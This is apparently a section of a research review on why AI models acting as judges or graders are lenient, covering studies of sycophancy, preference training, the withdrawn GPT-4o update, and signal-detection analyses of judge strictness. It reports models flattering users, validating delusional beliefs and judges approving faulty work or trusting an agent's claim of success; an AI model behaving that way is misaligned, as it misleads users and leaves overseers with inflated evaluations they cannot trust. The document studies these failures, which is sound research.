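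| Study and task | Measure of capability | Measure of leniency | Ground truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, MT-bench | Average mark from the panel | Average mark given | None | Almost no relation (0.10), though the strongest model was the most lenient |
| Zhu and colleagues, MindEval | Average mark from the panel | Average mark given | None | Stronger models stricter (−0.90) |
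| Alexander, models' projects | Average mark from the other six graders | Average mark given | None | The two best writers were the two strictest graders |
| Alexander, students' projects | Average mark from the other six graders | Difference from human marks | Teaching assistants' marks | Stronger models stricter (about −0.7) |
| Chang and colleagues, customer service | Model size | Average score given | Which transcript is better | Larger models stricter (−0.70), because of the five largest |
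| Jukiewicz, student programs | Size within a product family | Average grade given | Teachers' grades | Depends on the company |
| Raad and colleagues, human rights | None | Verdicts on borderline answers | Expert labels for clear cases | Large differences, but no test of capability |
| Thakur and colleagues, trivia | Agreement with people as a judge | Balance of the two kinds of error | Human labels | Better judges mostly stricter |

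These studies are good evidence against the claim that the most capable models are generally the most lenient. The only clear example is Gemini 3 Flash on MT-bench, and an almost equally capable model was the strictest judge on the same test. In *Agents-as-Peers*, agents that received higher marks also tended to give lower marks.

The case for the opposite rule, that more capable models are stricter, is weaker. Most of the correlations are based on five or seven models, and the same companies' models appear in several of the studies. The studies also measure capability very differently. Model size is a poor proxy for ability, and a panel's average mark partly reflects its members' preferences.

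A judge can be stricter than other models and still pass too much. In the computer-use test by Sun and colleagues, even the strongest judges wrongly accepted more work than they wrongly rejected. But in both comparisons with human markers on student work, every model gave lower marks than people did. Developers therefore need to test a strong judge on the work it will grade to find out whether it passes too much.

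### Why the direction changes

How lenient a judge seems depends partly on the quality of the work being judged. Weak judges often give similar marks to everything, which makes them lenient towards bad work and strict towards good work. On MT-bench, Qwen 2.5 7B gave all five models scores between 7.87 and 8.02. It scored Gemini's answers about 0.7 points below the panel's average and its own about 0.9 points above.

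The choice of answers can therefore reverse the result, even with the same judges and instructions. The correlation between the five judges' capability and leniency is +0.60 on answers from the three strongest models and −0.60 on answers from the two weakest. Qwen is the strictest judge on the first set and the second most lenient on the other.

The task also affects how a weak judge fails. Jukiewicz told each model to solve the programming problem first and then compare its solution with the student's. As noted earlier, a judge that works this way errs mostly by rejecting good work, which could explain why GPT-4.1 nano was so strict. A conversation usually has no single solution to compare against, so a weak judge may rely more on whether the reply sounds good and give high marks to poor work.

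The scale and the marking rules can also change which judge looks lenient. GPT-4o-mini gave the student programs an average grade of 0.52, compared with 0.29 from GPT-4.1 nano. But the two models gave full marks almost equally often, to 26% and 27% of the programs. GPT-4o-mini gave half marks to another 51%, while GPT-4.1 nano gave zero to 69%. The two judges are therefore about equally strict if only full marks count as a pass, but if half marks are enough, GPT-4o-mini passes 77% of the programs and GPT-4.1 nano passes 31%.

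In Alexander's test, made-up data earned a zero under the rules, so a grader that spotted it gave a much lower mark than one that missed it. When many projects break such a rule, a grader that spots more violations will give lower marks on average, even if its general standards are no higher.

Differences between companies can be as large as differences in capability. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both received 86% for their own projects, but Luna marked students about 20 points lower than DeepSeek did. Models from one company also tend to grade alike. In the programming study, the three GPT-5 models' grades correlated with each other at between 0.80 and 0.89. A study that compares OpenAI's strongest model with another company's weakest may mostly measure differences between the companies.

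Each study also includes so few models that adding or removing one can change the result. On MT-bench, leaving out Gemini 3 Flash changes the correlation between capability and leniency from 0.10 to −0.80.

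## Why might preference training make a judge agreeable?

Many of the judges described earlier accept far more bad work than they should. One popular explanation is preference training: people reward chatbots for being agreeable, so a chatbot that works as a judge also grades agreeably. The explanation depends on four claims:

1. People, and the reward models that learn from their choices, sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy.
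2. Training a model on those preferences makes it more agreeable.
3. A model that is agreeable towards users is also lenient when it grades somebody else's work.
4. More capable models are more agreeable in this way.

Reasonable evidence supports the first two claims, though the effects are smaller and less uniform than people often assume. The evidence on capability is mixed. The most important claim is that agreeableness in chat carries over to grading, because without it the other claims apply only to chatbots. Studies of sycophancy hardly test this claim.

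### Do people prefer agreement to accuracy?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of replies from the HH-RLHF collection of human comparisons. They used GPT-4 to describe how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, and then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, but people also rewarded truthfulness.

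*From Preference Data to Personalization* is a newer and larger test. The undue agreement its graders flagged, mentioned earlier, doesn't show that people chose those replies over better ones, so the paper also compares each preferred reply with the rejected one. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time. The figure was also about 59% for Chatbot Arena, but only 52% for Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries.

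Much of this preference is harmless, because users are often right. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, people clearly favoured agreement with valid factual claims. The results for invalid moral or personal claims varied much more. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply's win rate was 23.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

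One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) predict that the bias will be strongest when the same person writes the message and picks the reply, because someone with a mistaken belief may well prefer a reply that agrees with it. The Chatbot Arena result fits this prediction, but the three collections also differ in topics, instructions and participants.

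Adding more raters may not remove this kind of bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that shared working conditions can bias raters in the same direction. Developers often check quality by measuring how well raters agree, which would miss an error they all make.

### Reward models and AI judges have different tastes

A reward model learns from human choices, so it could pick up the same preference. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, which is often enough to matter in training.

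*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges preferred flattering replies more often than people did. The researchers generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o then wrote two replies to each question, differing mainly in how much they flattered the user. Three people compared each pair, and the majority preferred the flattering reply about 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time.

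With only 100 pairs, the human figure could easily be wrong by ten points, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points or more. The replies also flattered the person who had asked the question rather than the judges, which makes the result more relevant to grading than most work on sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested four open reward models trained on a large public collection of preferences. These models chose the flattering reply about as often as people did, or less often. This is some evidence against the claim that the judges learned to favor flattery from people, since reward models trained on human choices should then favor it too. However, the companies behind the three judges use their own data and reward models, so they may still have introduced the bias in training.

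The test also provides little evidence about how judges treat accuracy. In the paper's example, the flattering reply begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", which is irritating but not false. A judge that favors such an opening might still reject a reply that gets the facts wrong.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports a case in which an AI judge did better than a reward model. The test used questions about events that had never happened and compared replies with and without invented details. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, gave higher scores to the replies with invented details, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, preferred them only about 16% of the time. A reward model's faults are therefore a poor guide to an AI judge's faults, even though both evaluate text.

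### How a slight preference becomes a large one

The formula given earlier for the chance that a person prefers one reply to another is the Bradley–Terry model. It can also run in reverse, to find the reward gap that matches a given preference. If people prefer reply A to reply B with probability q, the gap is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(q / (1 − q))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 55% of the time people choose a reply that agrees with it over one that corrects it. The reward model will then score agreement ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 higher than correction.

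For the training step that follows, Shapira and colleagues write the goal as choosing the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, E is the average over the model's replies and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's replies have moved from the starting model's. The number β sets how hard the training pushes, so a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting. (Some papers put β where 1/β stands here, which reverses its meaning.)

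This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the starting model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by exp(β · r), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

If all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies earn another, this reduces to a simple rule for the odds of agreement:

odds after training = odds before training × (q / (1 − q))^β

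With q = 0.55, the fraction is about 1.22. The table shows how often the tuned model would agree with the false belief, given how often it agreed before tuning.

| Training pressure, β | Starting at 50% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 23% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 41% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 88% | 65% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 98% | 93% | 36% |

At β = 1, a model that started at 50% agreement ends up agreeing as often as people chose the agreeing reply. At higher β, it goes well beyond that rate, because training aims to earn a high reward rather than to reproduce the mix of choices people made. The same process can equally make a model less agreeable. If people chose the agreeing reply only 45% of the time, a model that started at 50% would agree only 12% of the time at β = 10.

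The starting point also matters. For weak pressure, the change in the rate of agreement is approximately

β · p(1 − p) · Δ

where p is the starting rate and Δ is the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies. The term p(1 − p) is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it almost always corrects the user. A model that firmly knows the right answer therefore has less agreement for training to amplify. This is a reason to expect capable models to be less sycophantic about facts, which runs against the fourth claim.

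Real replies earn different rewards, which can change the result. Suppose agreement has a 55% chance of winning in nine comparisons out of ten, but only a 5% chance in the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing reply endorses something dangerous. Agreement is favoured in most comparisons, but the average of ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is agreement's chance of winning, is about −0.11, so the reward model scores correction higher on average. The opposite can also happen when training optimises strongly for reward, because a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards come to dominate the model's output. Knowing that most people lean slightly towards agreement is therefore not enough to predict what training will do.

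### What happens when developers train on preferences

Shapira and colleagues checked the theory by generating several replies to each question and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies made the output more sycophantic where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. A model tuned with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than before that training.

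Sharma and colleagues found similarly mixed results with the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. As they optimised replies more strongly for its score, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a version that favoured truthful replies by adding an explicit request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored. Using this version to pick the best of several replies gave more truthful results, so the original must have ranked some truthful replies below less truthful ones.

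Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* that preference training can also amplify a bias the judge does not favor. They trained a small model so that, on certain prompts, its better replies contained the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the replies by quality. When two replies were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but preference training still raised the share of replies containing the word from 19% to about 100%.

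This happened because a comparison records which reply won but not why. Preference training could make agreement more common in the same way if agreeable replies also tend to be clearer or more polite. However, Hahm and colleagues made the link between the word and quality unusually strong, and the bias stopped growing when they removed that link. Their experiment shows that this process can happen, but it doesn't show that the process explains sycophancy in commercial models.

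AI judges can also make a model more agreeable when they supply the reward. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes training a small Llama model with rewards from an AI judge whose rubric emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than when the rubric played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

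### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes can favour more agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful on their own, together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

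This account supports the claim that training on approval can make a model more agreeable. It also shows that the effect depends on what else the developer rewards, since the main signal, according to OpenAI, had been working against sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company would change its training to steer the model away from sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we can't tell how much the user ratings contributed.

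OpenAI's checks also failed to stop the release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, though user approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive user results.

### Are more capable models more sycophantic?

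Early research, including a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues, suggested that sycophancy tends to increase with model size and often becomes more pronounced after preference training, according to Shapira and colleagues. Later results conflict with the finding on size. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues, which reported that preference training and similar tuning increased sycophancy in longer conversations while greater size reduced it. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4, the strongest of the five assistants they tested, was the least affected when a user suggested a wrong answer.

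In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's results for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI agent played users in long conversations, including some who appeared delusional. All the models struggled with sycophancy to some degree except o3, a reasoning model and one of OpenAI's most capable at the time.

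o3 was only a partial exception. Bowman and colleagues report familiar forms of sycophancy in every model. In one conversation, after the agent had given o3 instructions that stressed empathy, o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient's increasingly implausible story that her oncologist was poisoning her. Still, o3 did better than the others overall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sycophancy simply rises with capability. Reasoning training alone doesn't explain o3's result, because o4-mini was also a reasoning model and struggled with sycophancy.

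The worst behaviour, however, was validating delusional beliefs. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, the more advanced of the general-purpose models in the test, were particularly prone to it. Between the two Anthropic models, at least, the larger one did worse. Bowman and colleagues warn that the scores' absolute values aren't meaningful, so we can't use them to determine how large these differences were.

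More recently, Nogueira and colleagues tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, ranging from abortion to climate change. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who either asked the assistant for its opinion or argued one side over five turns. Another model then judged the assistant's final position. The researchers counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if it sided both with a user who supported the claim and with a user who opposed it. The table shows results for the larger and smaller models from four companies.

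| Company | Model | Sycophantic when asked for an opinion | Sycophantic when the user argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Maritaca AI | Sabiá-4 | 60.5% | 92.1% |
| | Sabiazinho-4 | 50.0% | 78.9% |

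When the user argued, the larger model was more sycophantic than the smaller one at three companies and equally sycophantic at Google. This partly supports the fourth claim, although several of the gaps are small. GPT-5.4, for example, gave way on only four more topics than GPT-5.4-mini. When the user asked for an opinion, Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less sycophantic than Gemini 3.1 Flash.

The differences between companies were larger. Among the big models, the rate under argument ranged from 24% for Kimi K2 to 95% for Llama 4 Maverick. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that developers can reduce sycophancy through training. The rate isn't an error rate, because many of the topics have no agreed answer. A larger model might give way more often partly because it is better at following an argument and finding a point to concede.

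### From flattering users to grading strangers

Agreeableness can explain lenient judging only if it carries over from conversation to grading anonymous work, where there is no user to please.

Habits learned in preference training may carry over to judging, because the same trained model writes both its verdicts and its other replies. If people reward encouraging comments on their own essays and code, the model may learn to be encouraging about such work in general. It might then describe an anonymous piece of work just as generously and give it a high mark to match.

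But the usual tests of sycophancy can't detect this. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants to comment on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems, first with no hint of the user's view. They then added a sentence saying, for example, that the user wrote the text or really liked it. The comments became more positive, and they became more negative when the user disliked the text. This test measures only how much the comments changed, not how generous they were at first, which is what matters when a model grades anonymous work.

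Suppose two models mark the faulty library summary out of 5. The first gives it 2, or 4 if the user claims to have written it. The second gives it 4 either way. Only the first is sycophantic by this test, but the second judges anonymous work more leniently.

Sycophancy can also make a grader harsher, depending on what the developer seems to want. A model that tends to agree with users will criticise a text they dislike. If a developer's prompt shows that they expect mistakes, a sycophantic judge might reject too much.

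A grading prompt also lacks some of the cues that bring out sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports tests of 14 models in which placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, while adding long analytical text with no personal information lowered it slightly. Most grading prompts are more like the analytical text than the user profile.

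Some models that flatter users can evidently still recognise flattery when they act as judges. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 was one of the two models most prone to encouraging delusional users, yet Anthropic could use it to find this behaviour when it scored the test conversations. It usually scored them without being told which model it was judging, and people reviewed some of the results. However, its instructions specified what to look for, and there is no complete set of human labels to measure how much it missed.

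Comparing models across studies, which used different kinds of work, gives conflicting hints about whether sycophantic assistants are also lenient judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least sycophantic assistant in the tests by Nogueira and colleagues, but it was among the most generous graders in Alexander's test of data science projects. Llama 4 Maverick was the most sycophantic assistant when the user argued, and it was also the second most lenient of the 25 judges of customer-service transcripts.

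*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes closest to testing whether agreeableness in chat carries over to grading, because its judges evaluated replies meant for someone else. But the judges compared replies with each other, which doesn't show how good a reply must be for a judge to approve it. The paper also didn't measure how much the same three models flatter their own users, or how they judged before preference training.

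A direct test would have the same model grade the same anonymous work before and after preference training, with the correct verdicts known in advance. If the training makes the model more agreeable, its criterion c should fall while its discrimination d′ stays about the same. If d′ also falls, some of the extra approvals may come from errors that the tuned model no longer detects.

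## Is preference training the cause, or something else?

Preference training may well make AI judges more lenient, but no published experiment appears to show that it does. The most direct argument is based on comparing open models that also differ in many other ways. Studies that follow one model through its training provide better evidence, and in two of them much of the change in the model's judgments happened before preference training began.

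### Seven open models grade the same replies

Keeman and Keeman tested three commercial judges on chatbot replies to people in distress, then gave the same grading prompt to seven open-weight models. They used the commercial judges' average score as the standard and checked whether each open model also flagged the replies that this average marked as safety failures.

Three of the models often failed to return scores in the required format. Llama 3.1 8B used it for only 22% of the replies, Mistral Nemo for 47% and Gemma 2 9B for 56%. Three others followed the format but gave nearly everything 4 or 5 out of 5. Qwen3 8B and Phi-4 caught 0% of the failures, and Qwen3 14B caught 2%. When a chatbot's reply encouraged the user to depend on it emotionally, the commercial judges gave the reply 0 or 1 for keeping healthy boundaries, while Qwen gave it 5. Only Gemma-4-26B both followed the format and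 used the low end of the scale, and it caught 31% of the failures.

Qwen3 14B barely outperformed a model about half its size, so Keeman and Keeman conclude that this leniency depends on a model's family and preference training, not its size. They think ordinary preference training makes a model agreeable, and that an agreeable judge bunches its scores near the top. They suggest that frontier models do better because developers deliberately train them to grade critically. That is plausible, but the paper presents no evidence about how these developers trained their models.

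The comparison can't show that preference training is responsible, because Gemma-4-26B and the Qwen models also differ in developer, training text and design. Gemma has almost twice as many parameters as Qwen3 14B, although it uses only about 4 billion of them at a time, so size may still matter. Model family doesn't reliably predict how well a model judges either. Google also makes Gemma 2 9B, which failed on format, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was the most lenient of the three commercial judges. To isolate the effect of preference training, the researchers would have needed to test the same model before and after that training.

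It's also unclear whether Qwen was lenient or couldn't tell good replies from bad ones. A lenient judge that could tell them apart would still give better replies higher scores. Across all 3,000 replies, Qwen3 14B's overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the commercial judges' average, so Qwen and the commercial judges hardly agreed about which replies were better. The narrow range of Qwen's scores may have hidden some of its ability, but the result still looks at least partly like a lack of skill, which Keeman and Keeman argue isn't the problem.

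They then trained Gemma-4-26B on scores that they had adjusted using a psychologist's ratings. The share of failures it caught, as defined by those adjusted scores, rose from 22% to 49%. Most of the test replies had apparently also been in the training data, so the improvement on new replies may be smaller. In the study by Sun and colleagues, extra training also made a small judge of computer tasks stricter. Training can therefore reduce leniency, but that doesn't show that earlier training caused it.

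### The obvious experiment and its problem

A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example conversations, and preference training usually comes later. The obvious experiment is to have a model grade the same work before and after post-training.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They were studying how well a set of written criteria can capture people's preferences, and whether post-training affected the answer. The models scored research papers, public comments on proposed US regulations, and short stories, using 24 criteria for each.

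The researchers first checked that each judge had the basic competence to tell real texts from shuffled words. They mixed 30 real texts with 30 texts of shuffled words and measured how reliably the judge scored the real ones higher. They required a result of at least 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Gemma-3-12B, base | Gemma-3-12B, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 0.75 | 0.999 |
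| Public comments | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Short stories | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The base model failed all three tasks and did no better than chance on public comments. The Llama base model passed or nearly passed, but it scored every text either 0 or 10. After post-training, Llama gave the same score in 67% to 95% of its verdicts, depending on the task.

Spangher and colleagues conclude that base models of these sizes can't apply a rubric. Post-training therefore created a working judge, and any effect on the judge's standards is mixed up with that much larger change. The study also measured how well the scores predicted people's choices, and that depends on how the judges ranked the texts. Even without the first problem, the result wouldn't have shown whether post-training made the judges more lenient.

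A simpler task may avoid the problem. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, showed models four worked examples, then asked them to label claims in social-media posts as true or false. They compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the words "True" and "False", so the model didn't have to choose a mark. The base models answered in the right format and assigned "False" a higher probability for false claims than for true ones. These models were also larger, with 24 to 70 billion parameters, so the format may not be the only reason they succeeded.

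### The judge can't do the task

A judge may approve bad work because it can't find the error. If so, its d′ should be low, its false approvals should fall mostly on problems it can't solve, and giving it an answer key should help a lot.

Some evidence suggests that AI judges make grading errors because they can't solve the problems themselves. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 graded mathematics much better when it had an answer key. But GPT-4 could solve some of those problems itself, so inability wasn't the only cause of its errors.

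Inability also doesn't explain why a judge errs towards approval. A judge that can't tell good work from bad could just as easily reject everything. As shown earlier, if a judge checks work by solving the problem itself, its mistakes will mostly be rejections of good work. Inability therefore leads to leniency only if the judge also has some reason to approve when in doubt.

### Approval is a sensible default

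One such reason is that most of the work a judge sees may be good. Suppose a share g of the work is valid, accepting an invalid piece costs A, and rejecting a valid piece costs R. If the two bell curves are equally wide, the criterion that minimises the total cost is

c = (1/d′) · ln[(1 − g)A / (gR)]

In the earlier example, 92.5% of the summaries were faithful and the lenient judge had a d′ of 1.08. If accepting a faulty summary is as bad as rejecting a faithful one, the best value of c is −2.33, a much more lenient threshold than the judge's actual −1.21. At −2.33, the judge would accept more than 99% of the faithful summaries and catch only about 4% of the faulty ones. A judge can therefore be very lenient without any tendency to please.

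Because the formula divides by d′, the same expectation produces less leniency in a better judge. At a d′ of 3, the best value of c would be −0.84. This may be one reason more capable models were often stricter in the earlier comparisons.

On this account, a judge should become stricter when it learns that errors are common. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran a similar test on a different kind of judgment, asking models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Laubrock told the models in one version of the prompt that about 20% of the texts came from an AI, and in another that 80% did. This change raises the odds of a text being AI-written from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge's odds should also rise 16-fold. The base models adjusted less than this, and most of the post-trained models adjusted more.

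Models can therefore take a stated error rate into account, at least on this task, and post-training changes how strongly they do so. The experiment doesn't show what rate a judge assumes when the prompt gives none. Stating the true rate won't always make a judge stricter. In Jain and colleagues' study of student programs, so few comments were invalid that a judge given the true rate could reasonably have approved almost all of them. The formula suggests that a developer who wants to catch the invalid ones should also tell the judge that missing one is a serious mistake.

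### The judge believes the author

A judge may also approve bad work because the author says it is good. If so, removing or reversing the author's claim should reduce false approvals.

In the study by Sun and colleagues, the judges of computer tasks relied heavily on the agent's own account. Cai and colleagues provide clearer evidence about leniency, because adding a plausible explanation to an answer made judges more willing to approve it without clearly changing how well they told good answers from bad. The training was the same in both conditions, so the explanation alone caused the increase in approval.

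Preference training could still be why judges are so trusting. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested this with OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes a copy, or checkpoint, after each training stage. The study measured how well each checkpoint distinguished sound descriptions of research methods from incoherent ones. The score fell from 0.44 after SFT to 0.39 after preference training with DPO, then rose to 0.61 after training that rewards answers a program can check. But the model's scores for spotting fabricated statistics stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 at every stage.

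This weakness was already there after SFT, so preference training didn't create it. The cause may be missing information rather than trust, since a made-up figure can look just like a real one and a judge with no other source can't check it.

Other results suggest that preference training can make a model more deferential. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested checkpoints from four open training pipelines and found that, in all four, post-training increased agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt. The sharpest rise was in OLMo 3.1 32B, where DPO increased the effect from 19 to 42 on the paper's scale. A judge might defer in the same way to an agent that says it has finished its task, but the study didn't test grading.

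### The judge copies lenient human raters

People often rate one another generously, and models learn from what people write. If judges pick up leniency from this text, base models should already show it, and it should be strongest on subjective work.

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the chief executives of S&P 500 companies, one at a time, on a five-point scale, and found patterns familiar from human raters. About 60% of the executives received the middle rating, "meets expectations", and hardly any received the lowest two. The researchers then told the model to give each rating to a fifth of the executives, according to their rank. It gave only 0.2% the lowest rating and 3.4% the second lowest.

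GPT-5-mini's average rating under these instructions was 3.57, when it should have been 3. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain this, since a model with little information about an executive might reasonably choose the middle rating. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the ratings are high because the model learned from human writing about business leaders, which tends to be positive, but they didn't test this directly. The model has presumably also had preference training, which could have the same effect.

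In another experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five levels of quality, and a separate copy of the model rated them. On the ordinary scale, it mostly gave the weakest applications 2 or 3 instead of 1. When it saw five at a time and had to rate them by rank, it gave each rating to about a fifth of the applications. The model could evidently tell strong applications from weak ones, and much of its leniency therefore came from how it used the scale. But the test may have been unusually easy, because the same model wrote the applications.

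The leniency disappeared when there was an objective measure. Rilke and Sliwka used data from an earlier experiment in which people typed out text from hard-to-read images. Human supervisors saw one page of each worker's results and rated the worker out of 100. When the rating determined the worker's bonus, supervisors gave almost ten points more for the same results. GPT-5-mini had the same information, but the bonus changed its ratings by less than a tenth of a point.

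The model therefore didn't copy people's generosity when money was at stake. A general tendency to please might also have made it respond to the bonus, so the result is some evidence against that explanation too. However, the task was close to a calculation, which left little room for either bias.

Simple imitation also doesn't explain why all the models in the studies by Alexander and Jukiewicz marked students more harshly than their teachers did.

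### A test that could separate the explanations

The before-and-after test described earlier would be more informative if researchers reported d′ and c for the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after preference training. They could also change one part of the prompt at a time, because the explanations predict different effects.

| Explanation | What the checkpoints should show | What should reduce false approvals |
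|---|---|---|
| Preference training lowers the bar | c falls during preference training, while d′ stays about the same | Training on preferences that don't reward agreement |
| The judge can't do the task | False approvals fall as d′ rises | An answer key |
| Approval is the default | c is already low before preference training | Saying that errors are common or costly |
| The judge believes the author | c is already low when the author claims success | Removing the claim |
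| The judge copies human raters | c is already low in the base model, mainly on subjective work | Requiring a spread of marks |

More than one explanation could be right. Preference training might, for example, lower a bar that was already low.

No published study appears to have run this test on graded work. Laubrock used the closest method, measuring d′ and c for six base models and their post-trained versions. When the models judged whether a text came from a human or an AI, post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. Two of the models had checkpoints from each stage, and in both the change came during SFT, before preference training.

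Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Several base models judged these poorly, although their internal activity represented the truth, and post-training corrected their answers. Post-training can therefore make a model better or worse at using the information it represents, depending on the question.

Laubrock also fine-tuned one base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of the human-or-AI judgment. The extra examples improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages they made it rate human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. It seems a small amount of training on judgments can change a judge substantially, which makes it more plausible that developers have trained frontier models to grade critically. However, such training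 may not carry over to other kinds of work.

In AlDahoul and Zaki's fact-checking study, post-training made models from all six families better at telling true claims from false ones. Their measure doesn't show how readily the models accepted claims overall. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) tested Nemotron checkpoints on a task closer to grading. Three checkpoints, including one after supervised fine-tuning and one after reinforcement learning, checked the same 300 mathematical proofs, and an independent jury provided the correct verdicts. The checkpoints differed mainly in how selective they were. This suggests that training can change how strict a grader is, but the study examined training for olympiad mathematics, not preference training.

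### What the test would need to control

The content of the preference data matters as well as the training method. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed two versions of OLMo through similar training stages. The Instruct version developed a bias towards harmless options during DPO, but the Think version didn't. Instruct had learned from comparisons between chat replies, and Think from comparisons between strong and weak reasoning. A good test of leniency would train two copies of the same SFT checkpoint with DPO, one on each kind of data. If only the copy trained on chat preferences became more lenient, the likely cause would be those preferences rather than DPO itself.

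The simple formulas for d′ and c could also give wrong results, because they assume that the bell curves for correct and incorrect answers are equally wide. In Cacioli's tests, the curve for incorrect answers was 0.77 to 0.87 times as wide as the other in the base model, but only 0.52 to 0.63 times as wide in the instruction-tuned models.

Suppose the ratio is 0.6, and a checkpoint accepts 65% of valid work and 16% of invalid work. The simple formula gives a d′ of 1.4. If preference training only lowers the bar, the next checkpoint might accept 90% of valid work and 69% of invalid work, which gives a d′ of 0.8. The model would seem to have lost almost half its discrimination, although only its bar had moved. Researchers can avoid this mistake by recording the probability behind each verdict, as Laubrock did, and measuring discrimination across all possible bars.

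The test should also vary whose work the judge thinks it is grading. AlDahoul and Zaki similarly varied the occupation in a poster's profile. In its final verdicts, the base version of OLMo-2 32B was a net 0.9 percentage points more inclined to believe service and manual workers than professionals. That leniency disappeared during SFT. But the poster was always a third party, so the study can't show whether a model is more lenient toward its own user.

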